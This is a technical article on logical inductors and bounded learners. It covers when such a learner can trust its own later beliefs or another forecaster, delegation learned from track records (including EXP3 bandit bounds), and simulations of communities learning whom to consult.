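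The learner can therefore give A very different probabilities depending on how precisely the later price is specified. It gives A almost no chance given that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but about 50% given that the price is very close to 50 cents. It trusts its later self in general but can still see that its later self will get this sentence wrong if the price lands on the wrong side of 50 cents.

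The learner's knowledge of its present prices has a similar limit. If its price for A today is 70 cents, it learns to be nearly certain that the price is between 60 and 80 cents. But if the price is 60.001 cents, it may not be guaranteed to know that the price is above 60. This margin of uncertainty can shrink toward zero over time, but it need not reach zero on any particular day. Without the margin, a sentence about today's price could cause the same trouble as one about tomorrow's.

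### What the proof of Self-Trust rests on

Most of the proof takes place on the later day. By then, the later price of A is the learner's current price, and the learner knows it approximately. It therefore also knows the weight w approximately, and its estimate of A × w is close to its price for A multiplied by w. Since w is zero unless that price is above p, this product is at least p × w. So on the later day, the learner's estimate of

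A × w − p × w

is about zero or higher.

Three lemmas justify these steps. By the first, Expectations of Probabilities, the learner's estimate of its own current price is approximately correct. This follows from the second, Expectation Provability Induction: if a quantity is at least some number in every possibility consistent with the axioms, then over time the learner's estimate of it will be at least approximately that number. The third, Expectations of Indicators, lets the proof swap the price of A for an estimate of the quantity that is 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise, or the reverse.

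The last step brings the conclusion back to the present using Expectation Preemptive Learning, the version of Preemptive Learning for estimates. If the learner's estimate of A × w − p × w will always be about zero or higher on the later day, the learner must learn to make today's estimate about zero or higher too, which is the Self-Trust theorem. The other three theorems about future beliefs end with the same step.

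This last step corresponds to a trade that opens today and closes at the learner's own later price. Suppose Self-Trust fails by a fixed amount on infinitely many days. On one of them, the learner assigns a 40% chance to the later price of A being clearly above 70 cents, but assigns A a probability of only 60% if that happens. Suppose a contract takes effect only if the later price is clearly above 70 cents. The holder then pays 70 cents, whether or not A is true, and receives $1 if A is true.

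The learner's estimate of this contract today is 0.4 × (60 − 70), or minus 4 cents. Because it trades at its own prices, it will pay a trader 4 cents to take the contract. The trader then waits for the later day and sells the contract back:

| Later price of A | Learner's later price for the contract | Trader's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 0 cents | 4 cents |
| 75 cents | 5 cents | 9 cents |
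| 90 cents | 20 cents | 24 cents |

The trader makes at least 4 cents each time. If it waits for each trade to close before opening the next, it can repeat this without risking more than a fixed amount, and so exploits the learner.

An even simpler trade exploits a failure of No Expected Net Update. Suppose the price of A is 60 cents today, and the learner's estimate of the later price is 70 cents. A trader buys A for 60 cents and sells the learner a contract for 70 cents that pays the later price of A. On the later day, the trader sells A and uses the money to buy back the contract. It makes 10 cents whatever the later price is.

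These examples leave out some details. A trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so it can't jump from no order to a full order at an exact price. The learner's later estimate also averages the prices of more sentences than its present estimate does, so the tickets that make up a contract today differ slightly from the ones that make it up later. But both sets of tickets are worth nearly the same in every consistent possibility, and the difference in value shrinks to zero as the days pass.

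Neither trade depends on whether A is true, because the trader sells its interest in A before anyone finds out, if anyone ever does. This matches Self-Trust, which doesn't require the sentences to be decidable (provable or refutable from the axioms). Garrabrant and colleagues do require decidability in their calibration theorems, which compare the learner's prices with how often the sentences turn out to be provable.

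But the proof still requires the theorem prover to be able to settle claims about the learner's prices, even if it can never settle the sentences that the prices are for. When the later day arrives, the learner needs a roughly accurate estimate of its own price on that day, or it will misvalue the contract. If it kept getting such estimates wrong, a trader could bet against it and wait for the prover to compute what the price had been. The prover can always do this in principle, because the price is the output of a program that halts.

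### When does self-trust begin?

All of these results are asymptotic. For any margin of error, the prices for a given list of sentences eventually stay within it, but the theorems don't specify when. The criterion doesn't constrain any finite period, so a logical inductor's price sequence would still satisfy it if someone replaced the first million days of prices with random numbers.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general program can compute how long the prices of theorems take to converge. Suppose a program could give a day after which the price of a provable sentence would stay above any chosen level below $1, such as 99 cents. One could then test whether a sentence was provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the price contradicted the program's answer for some level. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it must eventually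 contradict one of those answers. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, but no program can decide in general whether a sentence of arithmetic is provable. This result isn't directly about self-trust, but the Self-Trust theorem doesn't give a convergence rate either.

The theorems also apply only to lists of sentences. If a learner must decide whether to leave a single bet to its later self, Self-Trust doesn't guarantee that its current opinion of that later self is sound. It guarantees only that the learner's errors would eventually become small over an endless series of such bets, provided an efficient program could write them out.

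The algorithm also needs an enormous amount of computation. Each time it tries a set of prices, it must check every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded, and 30 sentences have more than a billion combinations. The learner is bounded in the sense that a computer could run it, but it does far more work than the efficient traders that it is designed to withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a theoretical model and don't propose it for practical use.

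The learner also cannot choose to spend its time on the question it cares about, such as Goldbach's conjecture, rather than on other sentences. Its later self will have done more computing, but perhaps not the kind that would help with tonight's bet. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge, in their shorter paper, that how the learner updates its probabilities is not very transparent. Someone comparing prices from two successive days might find it hard to say why a price had changed.

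After the theory was published, people discussing it asked why the learner shouldn't start with the prices it eventually converges to. No program can do this, because the final prices would reveal which sentences are provable. Even if the learner could obtain them, fixed prices would not satisfy the criterion, and a trader could make unlimited gains against them. A weaker criterion apparently allows fixed prices, and using it instead seems to make no difference for algorithms that must work with every possible theorem prover. This question doesn't affect the theorems about future beliefs, which compare the same learner on two different days and don't cover a learner that starts with the final prices.

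## Does bounded self-trust extend to a different learner?

A logical inductor comes to trust its later self, even about sentences that no one will ever settle, because it has to trade at its own later prices. It doesn't have to trade at another learner's estimates, so it isn't obvious that the proof of self-trust applies to them.

Call the other learner Q, and write Q(A) for its probability for A. Q could be a second logical inductor, some other program, or a person. To get a trust condition for Q, we can put Q(A) where the Self-Trust theorem has the learner's own later price. Let v be the same continuous weight as in that theorem, but based on Q(A), so that it is above zero only when Q(A) exceeds p. The condition is

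E_now(A × v) ≳ p × E_now(v).

Roughly, this means that if the learner assumes Q's estimate will be above p, it gives A a probability of at least p. As before, A stands for an endless list of sentences, one for each day, and the errors shrink to zero over time.

There appears to be no published theorem about when one logical inductor can trust another in this sense. The trust theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues prove concern the learner's own later prices and the consistency of formal theories, and they say that even self-trust is subtle enough to deserve its own paper. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses a related problem in which two programs read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. He suggests that a logical inductor could give a probability to the other program's cooperating while it is still looking for a proof. The learner needs such predictions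 about the other program's behavior to estimate v, but they don't tell it whether to believe what the other program predicts. Someone has also suggested online, without a proof, merging two logical inductors by pooling their traders and keeping those that did best in their own markets.

The conclusions about Q below are therefore arguments, not published theorems. They apply Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems to a case their paper doesn't cover.

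### Where the proof breaks

The proof of Self-Trust has four steps. Here is what happens to each of them when Q's estimate replaces the learner's own later price:

| Step | Own later price | Q's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On the later day, the learner roughly knows the weight | Yes, because it roughly knows its own prices | Only if Q's estimate is available by then |
| Its estimate of A × weight is then close to its price for A times the weight | Yes | Yes, if it knows the weight |
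| That price is above p whenever the weight is above zero | Yes, by definition | Not guaranteed |
| What it will reliably estimate later, it learns to estimate now | Yes | Yes |

The third step is the serious problem. A high price for A on the later day is the learner's own confidence in A, but the learner may see a high estimate from Q without becoming confident in A.

The surviving steps still give a useful result. Suppose an efficient program can work out Q's estimate by the later day. The theorem called No Expected Net Update under Conditionals then applies with v as the weight:

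E_now(A × v) ≈ E_now(P_later(A) × v),

where P_later(A) is still the learner's own later price. So the learner trusts Q's unseen estimate only as far as it expects to agree with that estimate after seeing it.

A trade shows why the learner can distrust Q without penalty. Suppose the contract from the self-trust example, whose holder pays 70 cents for a $1 ticket on A, takes effect only if Q's estimate is clearly above 70%. If the learner again believes that such an estimate has a 40% chance of occurring, and that A would then have a 60% probability, it again pays a trader 4 cents to take the contract.

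When the estimate was the learner's own later price, the trader could always sell the contract back at a profit. Now suppose that on the later day Q's estimate is 90% and the learner's price for A is 60 cents. The learner values the contract at minus 10 cents, so the trader has to pay 10 cents to get rid of it. This happens four times in ten, so it costs the trader 4 cents on average, the same amount it received at the start.

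The trader does better by keeping the contract if Q is right. If A is true nine times in ten when Q's estimate is that high, the trader makes 20 cents on each contract that takes effect, or 12 cents on average including the initial payment. But it has to wait for someone to prove or refute A.

The one exception is a learner that always raises its price for A to at least 70 cents after seeing a high estimate from Q. The trader can then sell the contract back without a loss and keep the 4 cents, so the learner must start trusting Q in advance. Resale can make the learner trust Q earlier, but only if the learner would have come to trust Q anyway.

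If Q also had to trade at its own estimates, a trader could profit by buying A from the learner for 60 cents and selling it to Q for 90. But the logical induction criterion only counts trades with the learner, and in those the trader has just bought A at the learner's price.

### When Q is quick to compute

Suppose an efficient program can compute Q's estimate of each sentence on the day the sentence appears. Then one of the efficient traders runs that program and bets according to Q's estimates. If those estimates contain information that the learner's prices don't reflect, this trader can profit once the sentences are settled, so the learner's prices have to change.

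Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on varied pseudorandom frequencies makes this precise. It assumes that the theorem prover eventually proves or refutes every sentence on the list, and that Q's estimates have no detectable bias. This second assumption means that no efficient method of picking out sentences, even one that uses the learner's prices, finds a group for which Q's estimates are too high or too low on average in the long run. The learner's price for each new sentence then gets closer and closer to Q's estimate, so the learner ends up following Reflection towards Q, at least approximately.

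A learner can also correct a biased Q. Suppose that only 70% of the sentences to which Q assigns 90% probability are true, and that no efficient method can identify the true ones. The same theorem then implies that the learner will price those sentences at about 70 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to the relationship between the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced brilliant claims, often without rigorous proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. In the analogy, Ramanujan is a program that quickly writes out true mathematical claims whose proofs get longer and longer. The learner is Hardy. After verifying enough of the claims, it starts giving new ones a probability near 1 as soon as they appear, long before it could prove them.

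A logical inductor can therefore trust a different source, because a trader can wait for the proofs. The trader buys one of the claims whenever its price is too low, holds it until the proof arrives, and then buys another. The proofs can take any amount of time, provided they eventually arrive. Once the learner's own prices contain Q's knowledge, though, it has little reason to delegate to Q.

### When Q is slow but the answers arrive

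Delegation is more useful when Q is a program that takes too long to run. Suppose Q will eventually print its estimate and the prover will eventually settle each sentence, but the learner must act before either happens. This is close to Alice's week-long weather program, except that the sentences are mathematical.

The contract with threshold p pays A × v − p × v, a definite number that no one knows yet. Garrabrant and colleagues have a version of their pseudorandomness theorem for quantities like this. If the quantities average at least zero in the long run on every selection of days that an efficient program could make in advance, the learner's estimate of each new quantity will be about zero or higher. For the contracts, this conclusion is exactly the trust condition for Q.

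A learner can therefore come to trust a program that it can't yet run. Unlike self-trust, this trust depends on how good Q's estimates are. If Q's high estimates reliably lost money, the same theorem with the signs reversed would lead the learner to expect the losses.

Good overall calibration isn't enough. Suppose Q gives every sentence 80%, and 80% of the sentences are true, but this includes all the even-day sentences and only 60% of the odd-day ones. A learner that notices the pattern will give a new odd-day sentence about 60% and will be right not to trust Q's 80%. For the theorem to apply, Q's high estimates have to be reliable on odd days, even days and every other selection an efficient program could make before seeing them.

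The theorem requires less on timing. A trader who bets on Q has to wait for the results, so it can test Q only occasionally. The theorem therefore considers only patient selections, which place a limited total weight on the days between any day n and some much later day f(n), where f can grow extremely fast.

Patience also makes the tests fairer. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences that comes in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. If Q can't predict the digits, it should give every sentence 50%. But after a cluster of a billion true sentences, Q will look badly calibrated, because nearly all the sentences it gave 50% were true. A patient test uses only a few sentences from each cluster, so about half of the sentences it uses should be true.

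Another theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, requires less of Q but has a stricter condition on timing. The test days must be far enough apart for a program to work out each result before the next test. In the version for estimates, the learner's average estimate on those days approaches the average of the true values, however irregular those values are.

For example, suppose that Q's estimate is clearly above 70% on half of the test days, and that A is true on 80% of those days. The contract is then worth 5 cents on average (half of the 10-cent difference between 80 and 70), and the learner's average estimate of its value will approach 5 cents too. If A were true on only 60% of those days, the learner's average estimate would approach minus 5 cents instead.

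The test days can be very far apart. If it takes 2^n steps to find out what Q thought on day n and whether it was right, a suitable series of test days starts with 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next is a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The guarantee is also about averages, so the learner could still overvalue some contracts and undervalue others.

### When the answers never arrive

Now suppose Q's estimates always become known, but the prover can never settle the sentences. A trader who believes Q can buy tickets from the learner, but they never pay out, and the trader can only sell them back at the learner's price. The criterion then allows one learner to treat Q as an expert and another to treat it as an anti-expert.

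Take two sentences, U and V, that the prover can never prove or refute, and suppose that it can't rule out any combination of their truth values either. Each day, a slow calculation selects one of them, for example by checking whether some remote digit of π is even. A is the claim that the selected sentence is true. Q gives A 90% if the calculation selects U and 10% if it selects V. Before the calculation is finished, each selection looks equally likely. Here are two learners with the same theorem prover:

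| | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Price of U | 90 cents | 10 cents |
| Price of V | 10 cents | 90 cents |
| Probability of A today | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of A if Q's estimate is above 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Expected gain from letting Q decide whether to buy A for 50 cents | 20 cents | −20 cents |

Both learners trust their own later selves. The first expects to agree with Q once the calculation is finished, the second expects to hold the opposite opinion, and neither will ever get evidence that it is wrong.

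This example assumes that logical inductors with these prices exist, which we can show by adding one trader to Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. The trader always assigns U a probability of 90%. When the price of U is x dollars, it orders 0.9 − x tickets. Under the trader's probability, the expected gain on each day's order is (0.9 − x)² dollars.

But the stubborn trader can't gain more than $3 in any possibility that the prover leaves open, because the algorithm chooses prices at which all the traders together gain at most $1, and the other traders can lose at most $2 between them. The prover never rules out U or its negation, so the trader's average gain over the two, weighted 90 to 10, can't exceed $3 either. This average is the sum of all the daily amounts (0.9 − x)². An endless series of squares can add up to $3 or less only if the squares shrink to zero, so the price of U must converge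 to 90 cents.

The learner is still a logical inductor after the stubborn trader is added. The same sums show that this trader can never lose more than $27, so it can't fund endless profits for anyone else. A second stubborn trader can hold V at 10 cents in the same way, and swapping the two traders' targets produces the second learner. The argument works for any target strictly between zero and $1.

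A learner still can't keep agreeing with just any Q. For example, if the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, the learner can't keep agreeing with a Q that assigns those sentences probabilities of 20% and 30%.

The learner also can't match Q's certainty about an unprovable sentence, because the price of such a sentence settles below $1. Suppose the prover uses the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, and Q is a set theorist who gives 100% to anything that follows from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC implies that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but those axioms can't prove their own consistency. Q is therefore certain that they are consistent, which the learner will always doubt to some extent.

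The learner can go much further with Q on claims that the prover can check. If ZFC is consistent, the learner becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from it, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. This trust does not extend to the general claim that ZFC will never produce a contradiction.

Someone could also have the learner assume that Q is trustworthy, for example by adding axioms saying that a sentence is true whenever Q gives it a probability of at least 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms like these produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms, as long as that set is consistent. But the trust then comes from whoever chose the axioms, since nothing the learner observed required it.

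### When Q's estimates stay private

In the last case, Q's estimate is never revealed, and the learner never sees what Q does with it. The learner can still have a sentence R that means "Q's estimate of A is high", but the prover never proves or disproves R.

Any logical inductor has a mirror image, made by swapping R with "not R" in every sentence. The prover's theorems are the same after the swap because they never mention R. If an efficient trader could exploit the mirror image, another trader could exploit the original by making the same swap in its orders. So the mirror image is also a logical inductor. If the original assigns A a probability of 90% when Q's estimate is high and 10% when it isn't, the mirror image assigns A 10% when the estimate is high and 90% when it isn't.

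A stubborn trader can make a learner initially treat Q as an expert by holding the price of the sentence "Q's estimate of A is high if and only if A is true" at 90 cents. If the trader holds the price at 10 cents instead, the learner initially expects Q to be wrong about A.

All this holds even if the prover eventually settles A. If it proves A, the learner that considered Q an expert concludes that the envelope probably contains a high estimate, while its mirror image concludes that the estimate is probably low. Knowing the answers doesn't help a learner judge Q if it never sees Q's estimates.

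The learner also can't rule out that Q's private estimates are high for exactly the true sentences, or that they are high for exactly the false ones. Each possibility can be written as an endless list of claims that a program can write out and that are consistent with each other and with the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor, in the limit, gives positive probability to all the claims on such a list being true together. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine which of the two possibilities should get more weight.

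### When two logical inductors agree

Two logical inductors with the same theorem prover agree in the limit on any sentence the prover settles. Both prices converge to $1 if the prover proves the sentence and to $0 if it refutes it.

The two learners can disagree forever about other sentences, as with their prices of 90 cents and 10 cents for U. Each learner's limiting prices must obey the laws of probability, but those laws allow different prices, much as they allow two people to have different priors.

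Two learners that come to agree about each settled sentence can also disagree permanently about new ones. Suppose the sentence for day n says that digit number 2^n of π is a 7. If no efficient method predicts these digits, an ordinary logical inductor will price each new sentence at about 10 cents. But Garrabrant and colleagues' method also works with a larger class of traders, including some that are allowed exponential time. The resulting learner still satisfies the original criterion, because no trader in the larger class can exploit it and that class includes all the original traders. Its traders can calculate the digits, so it will price each new sentence close to zero or $1.

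The two learners will therefore disagree about almost every new sentence on the day it appears, but only until the prover settles the digit. In this case, the weaker learner can trust the stronger one without knowing its prices, because the answers always arrive and the stronger learner's high prices are almost always right. Suppose someone offers a 50-cent ticket on a new sentence. The weaker learner would refuse it if deciding alone. If it lets the stronger learner decide, it expects to buy the ticket about one time in ten and gain 50 cents each time, so delegating is worth about 5 cents.

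## Can a track record justify deference when the estimates stay hidden?

A learner that never sees an expert's estimates can still find out how much it earns when the expert decides. Suppose Alice bets the learner's money on the weather every day. The learner sees each day's winnings but not her forecasts. It can treat "let Alice decide" as one of its options and learn from experience how much that option is worth.

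*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes how a bounded learner should use this kind of experience. The theory covers delegation, though the paper doesn't discuss it specifically. The learner faces an endless series of decisions, which may differ from day to day. Each time, it picks an option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which we can read as dollars. It tries to do well on the current decision and ignores any effect on later ones. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

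### Promises and tests

In each round t, the learner makes a choice and estimates the reward it will receive. The estimate is e_t and the actual reward is r_t. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward, h_t. One hypothesis might be "let Alice decide, and you will get 60 cents".

The learner must meet two requirements. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

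(1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t) ≤ 0 in the limit, where the sum covers rounds 1 to T.

This is easy to satisfy alone, because a learner could always give an estimate of zero and choose at random. The second requirement, called coverage, prevents that. The learner rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the learner's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times without any reason. If it keeps doing it forever, it needs evidence from tests, which are rounds in which it takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record after T rounds is

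Σ (r_t − h_t), where the sum covers the test rounds up to T.

This record must fall towards minus infinity in the rounds when the learner rejects the hypothesis, which means the test results must fall short of what the hypothesis predicted.

A learner that meets both requirements for every hypothesis in some set is a boundedly rational inductive agent for that set. If its estimates are too low, some hypothesis will outbid them and pass the tests. If they are too high, the learner must either earn what it estimated or violate the first requirement.

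### Six days with Alice

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet these requirements by running an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the learner's choice, and its bid becomes the learner's estimate. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so a hypothesis that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

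Suppose the learner can take a sure 50 cents each day or let Alice decide, which earns either $1 or nothing. Of three hypotheses, the optimist and the realist both recommend Alice, but the optimist promises 90 cents and the realist promises 60. The cautious hypothesis recommends the sure 50 cents and promises that amount. To keep the example short, each hypothesis starts with $1 and gets an allowance of 15 cents a day.

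| Day | Optimist's bid | Realist's bid | Winner | Reward from Alice's decision | Optimist's wealth afterwards | Realist's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.90 | $0.60 | Optimist | $0 | $0.25 | $1.15 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $0.60 | Realist | $1 | $0.40 | $1.70 |
| 3 | $0.40 | $0.60 | Realist | $1 | $0.55 | $2.25 |
| 4 | $0.55 | $0.60 | Realist | $1 | $0.70 | $2.80 |
| 5 | $0.70 | $0.60 | Optimist | $0 | $0.15 | $2.95 |
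| 6 | $0.15 | $0.60 | Realist | $1 | $0.30 | $3.50 |

The optimist loses most of its money on the first day. It saves its allowance, gets another chance on day 5 and fails again. Its record is then minus $1.80, because it promised 90 cents in each of two tests and delivered nothing. The learner's estimates over the six days total $4, the same amount it earned.

Two bad days are little evidence about Alice. But if her decisions pay 70 cents on average, each test lowers the optimist's record by an average of 20 cents, so the record falls without limit and the learner can keep rejecting the optimist. The realist delivers an average of 10 cents more than it promises, so the learner can't reject it forever.

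The auction also prevents lasting overestimation. Whenever the learner's estimate is too high, the winning hypothesis loses the difference. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so the learner's total overestimation can't exceed the money the hypotheses started with or received as allowances. In the full construction, the average allowance per round approaches zero, although each hypothesis still receives an unlimited amount over time.

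### What the learner earns in the long run

Suppose the rewards from letting Alice decide are independent random draws that average 70 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the learner's average reward will then be at least 70 cents in the long run. Consider a hypothesis that recommends Alice and promises 69 cents. Over an endless series of tests, the rewards exceed that promise by a cent on average, so the learner can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the learner's estimate is always at least 69 cents. Since the learner doesn't overestimate in the long run, it must earn at least that much on average. The same argument works for any other amount below 70 cents.

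If the sure payment varies from day to day, the learner will eventually let Alice decide on nearly every day when the payment is clearly below 70 cents, and take the payment on nearly every day when it is clearly above. The learner doesn't have to know Alice's average in advance, because some hypothesis in the set has roughly the right number and the learner can identify it through the tests.

A second version of the theorem covers deterministic rewards that depend on a calculation the learner can't do, such as finding remote digits of π. It requires that no method within the learner's computing power can pick out rounds on which the reward from delegating is higher or lower than its stated average.

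The learner can also discover *when* to delegate. The earlier expert tests machines for faults but starts from a 50% chance of a fault, when the right figure is 10%. Letting her decide about a 30-cent ticket gains 3.6 cents on average, and letting her decide about a 70-cent ticket loses 3.6 cents. If the two prices alternate, always delegating earns nothing, but delegating only at 30 cents earns 1.8 cents a round. A simple program can recommend this second policy, so once the rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner will earn at least that much in the long run without ever seeing the expert's estimates or finding out her prior.

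This approach suits a bounded learner because a hypothesis only has to name an option and a number, not reproduce the expert's calculations. The learner never has to find out what the expert thought, whereas a logical inductor can learn about an expert only from estimates or results that eventually become known. The learner does need somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. If a hypothesis could predict the learner's choices, it could always recommend a different option and predict that it will pay $1, and the learner would never test it.

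### Choosing among several experts

An older theory, known as adversarial bandits, gives a guarantee for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the learner chooses among K options, such as using its own judgement or letting one of several forecasters decide. Each option has a loss between 0 and 1, equal to how far its reward falls short of $1, and the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. An opponent may know the learner's method and set the losses in any way, but must fix each round's losses before the learner makes its random choice.

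The best-known method is EXP3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, describe it as follows:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an option at random, with probability p proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the loss ℓ of the chosen option, multiply that option's weight by exp(−ηℓ/p). Leave the other weights unchanged.

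Here η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), where T is the number of rounds. Dividing by p makes up for the losses the learner doesn't see. If the learner chooses an option a quarter of the time, each loss it observes for that option counts four times, which gives the right total on average.

Suppose the learner can choose between its own judgement and three forecasters, so K is 4, and it plans 1,000 rounds. Then η is about 0.026. If the learner picks Alice first and her decision earns nothing, her weight drops from 1 to 0.90, and its chance of picking her next drops from 25% to about 23%.

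Regret is the difference between the learner's expected total loss and that of the single option that does best over all the rounds. EXP3 guarantees that

regret ≤ √2 × √(TK ln K).

With four options, the bound works out as follows:

| Rounds | Largest possible regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.53 | $1.05 |
| 100 | $33 | 33 cents |
| 1,000 | $105 | 10.5 cents |
| 10,000 | $333 | 3.3 cents |
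| 1,000,000 | $3,330 | 0.3 cents |

After 10,000 rounds, the learner has earned on average at most 3.3 cents less per round than it would have by always relying on the best forecaster. This bound holds even if the forecasters are dishonest or incompetent.

This is an average over the learner's own random choices, and a single run can go much worse. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a modified method, EXP3.P, whose regret stays below a similar but higher limit with high probability. For four options and 10,000 rounds, the regret stays below about $2,156, or 22 cents a round, with 95% probability.

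They also show that no method can do very much better. With four options and 10,000 rounds, the learner will choose some option at most 2,500 times, which isn't enough to tell reliably whether that option succeeds 50% or 52% of the time. So some regret is unavoidable, and they prove it is $10 or more for at least one pattern of rewards.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to making low regret a requirement of rationality. Suppose one option always pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the learner's program chooses the first option and nothing if it chooses the second. A learner that doesn't randomise will miss out on 50 cents in every round, whichever it chooses, so its regret can't be low. Their own criterion requires only that the learner earn the 50 cents.

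### From average earnings to the next question

The learner can't use either theory to decide whether to trust an expert on a particular question. Suppose Alice has decided 900 bets about rain, earning 80 cents each on average, and 100 bets about share prices, earning 10 cents each. Deciding alone would have earned the learner 50 cents a bet. Alice did better overall, averaging 73 cents, but the learner should still decide alone if the next bet is about share prices.

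A learner can handle this by comparing policies, such as delegating only on rain, which would have earned 77 cents. Sato and Ito explain that a method called EXP4 extends EXP3 to a list of advisers who each recommend an option, and these advisers could be such policies. The hypotheses of Oesterheld and colleagues can draw the same distinction. But a new question may differ from the old ones in a way that none of the policies accounts for, and both guarantees would still hold if the learner got that one question wrong.

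A more basic problem is that earnings reveal very little about hidden estimates. Suppose one forecaster always gives rain a 60% or 40% chance, and a second gives 95% whenever the first gives 60%, and 5% whenever the first gives 40%. It rains on 70% of the days when their forecasts are high. If every ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 for rain, both forecasters buy on the same days and gain 20 cents per ticket on average. Their track records are identical however long the learner waits. If the price then rises to 90 cents, the first forecaster stops buying, but the second continues and loses 20 cents per ticket on average.

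A good record supports trust only for decisions like those that produced it. Value and Total Trust apply at every price, so a record of decisions at one price can't establish either.

### Communities that learn whom to consult

The theorems describe learners with endless time, whereas Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) simulated 1,000 rounds in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*. They made a simulated agent from each person's answers in an earlier study, which had asked 376 Americans to give probabilities for 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Half of the claims were true.

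Each agent has an urn that starts with one ball for every agent, including itself. In each round, the agent receives a random claim and draws a ball to decide whom to consult. The simulation then reveals whether the claim is true and compares the squared errors of the two agents' probabilities. If the consulted agent had the smaller error, the consulting agent adds another ball with that agent's name. Otherwise, it adds one with its own.

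Over time, the agents consulted the better judges more often. By the end of one typical run, how often others consulted an agent had a correlation of about 0.81 with the number of claims it classified correctly and about −0.53 with its average squared error, meaning that agents with lower error tended to be consulted more. Agents also had lower errors than they would have by relying only on themselves. This benefit was largest early on and then shrank somewhat, because an agent sometimes rewarded a poor judge for a lucky answer and kept consulting it.

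In a second version, all the agents drew from a single pooled urn, which works like a shared reputation. Over 1,000 simulations of each version, agents found the better judges faster with the pooled urn. The absolute differences in correlation were modest but very consistent.

The urn rule counts how often a source wins and ignores the size of the win. If an informant's squared error is 0.01 lower than the agent's nine times in ten and 0.5 higher the other time, the agent will mostly reward the informant, even though the informant's average error is worse. This might help explain why consultation matched correct classification more closely than it matched squared error.

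The study supports a weaker kind of trust than the one at issue here. The simulation reveals the truth in every round and scores the consulted agent's actual estimate, so the estimates are hidden only until after the choice. Douven and Kriegeskorte also say their aim is descriptive. They show that communities can come to rely on good judges through a very simple habit, but they leave open whether that reliance is justified.

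### Mistaking a fallible expert for a perfect one

The other study, *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025), simulates a learner that works alongside an expert on the same bandit problem. The learner sees what the expert's actions earn but not which actions the expert took. In each round, it can learn from either the expert's outcome or its own action and outcome, and it picks whichever it expects to be more informative about the best action.

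In one set of simulations with a perfect expert, this reduced the learner's regret after 500 rounds by 99% compared with a learner using only its own experience. In those simulations, the best action in the true world always gave the same distinctive outcome.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then tested a fallible expert, which took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise, in a setting with 500 possible worlds and 20 actions. They compared a learner that used only its own data, a naive learner that assumed the expert was perfect, and a learner that also estimated how often the expert took each action. The naive learner's regret stayed high. The third learner inferred that the expert was unreliable and relied on its own data instead.

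In the true world, the best action always gives an outcome of 2. The naive learner believes the expert is perfect, so the first time she acts randomly and gets, say, −17, it must rule out the true world. Once it has given that world a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise that probability. A learner that allows for the expert's errors still gives the true world some probability.

In another set of simulated worlds, the best action had the same pattern of outcomes in every world, and only its label changed. The expert's outcomes therefore taught the learner nothing about which action to take. But a learner that let a perfect expert act would still get the best outcomes, without finding out how. Learning from an expert and letting her decide can thus have quite different values.

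### Rare and irreversible decisions

A track record is least useful for the decisions that matter most, because people face them rarely. Sato and Ito point out that the EXP3 bound is almost meaningless when the number of rounds is below 2K ln K, where K is the number of options. With four options, that is about 11 rounds, and even after 100 rounds the bound allows a regret of 33 cents a round. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues guarantees good behaviour only in the limit, not after any finite number of rounds. They accept this because, they argue, no theory could tell people in practice at what odds to bet on an open mathematical problem.

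Deference is even harder to justify when decisions are irreversible. Suppose each of an expert's decisions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and otherwise turns out well. The chance of seeing no disaster is about 90% over 100 decisions and 37% over 1,000. A learner could therefore easily observe a long record without a disaster from an expert it should not have trusted.

Both theories also assume that the learner can survive its mistakes. They limit the loss in each round to $1, and another round always follows. The learner must keep testing any hypothesis whose promised reward keeps exceeding its own estimate, however dangerous the recommendation looks. If a single test could end the series, a guarantee about the long-run average would be useless. The learner would need some other reason to trust the expert before the first test, or it would have to try her advice on similar decisions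 with lower stakes and hope that she does as well when the stakes are high.

### Experts that change

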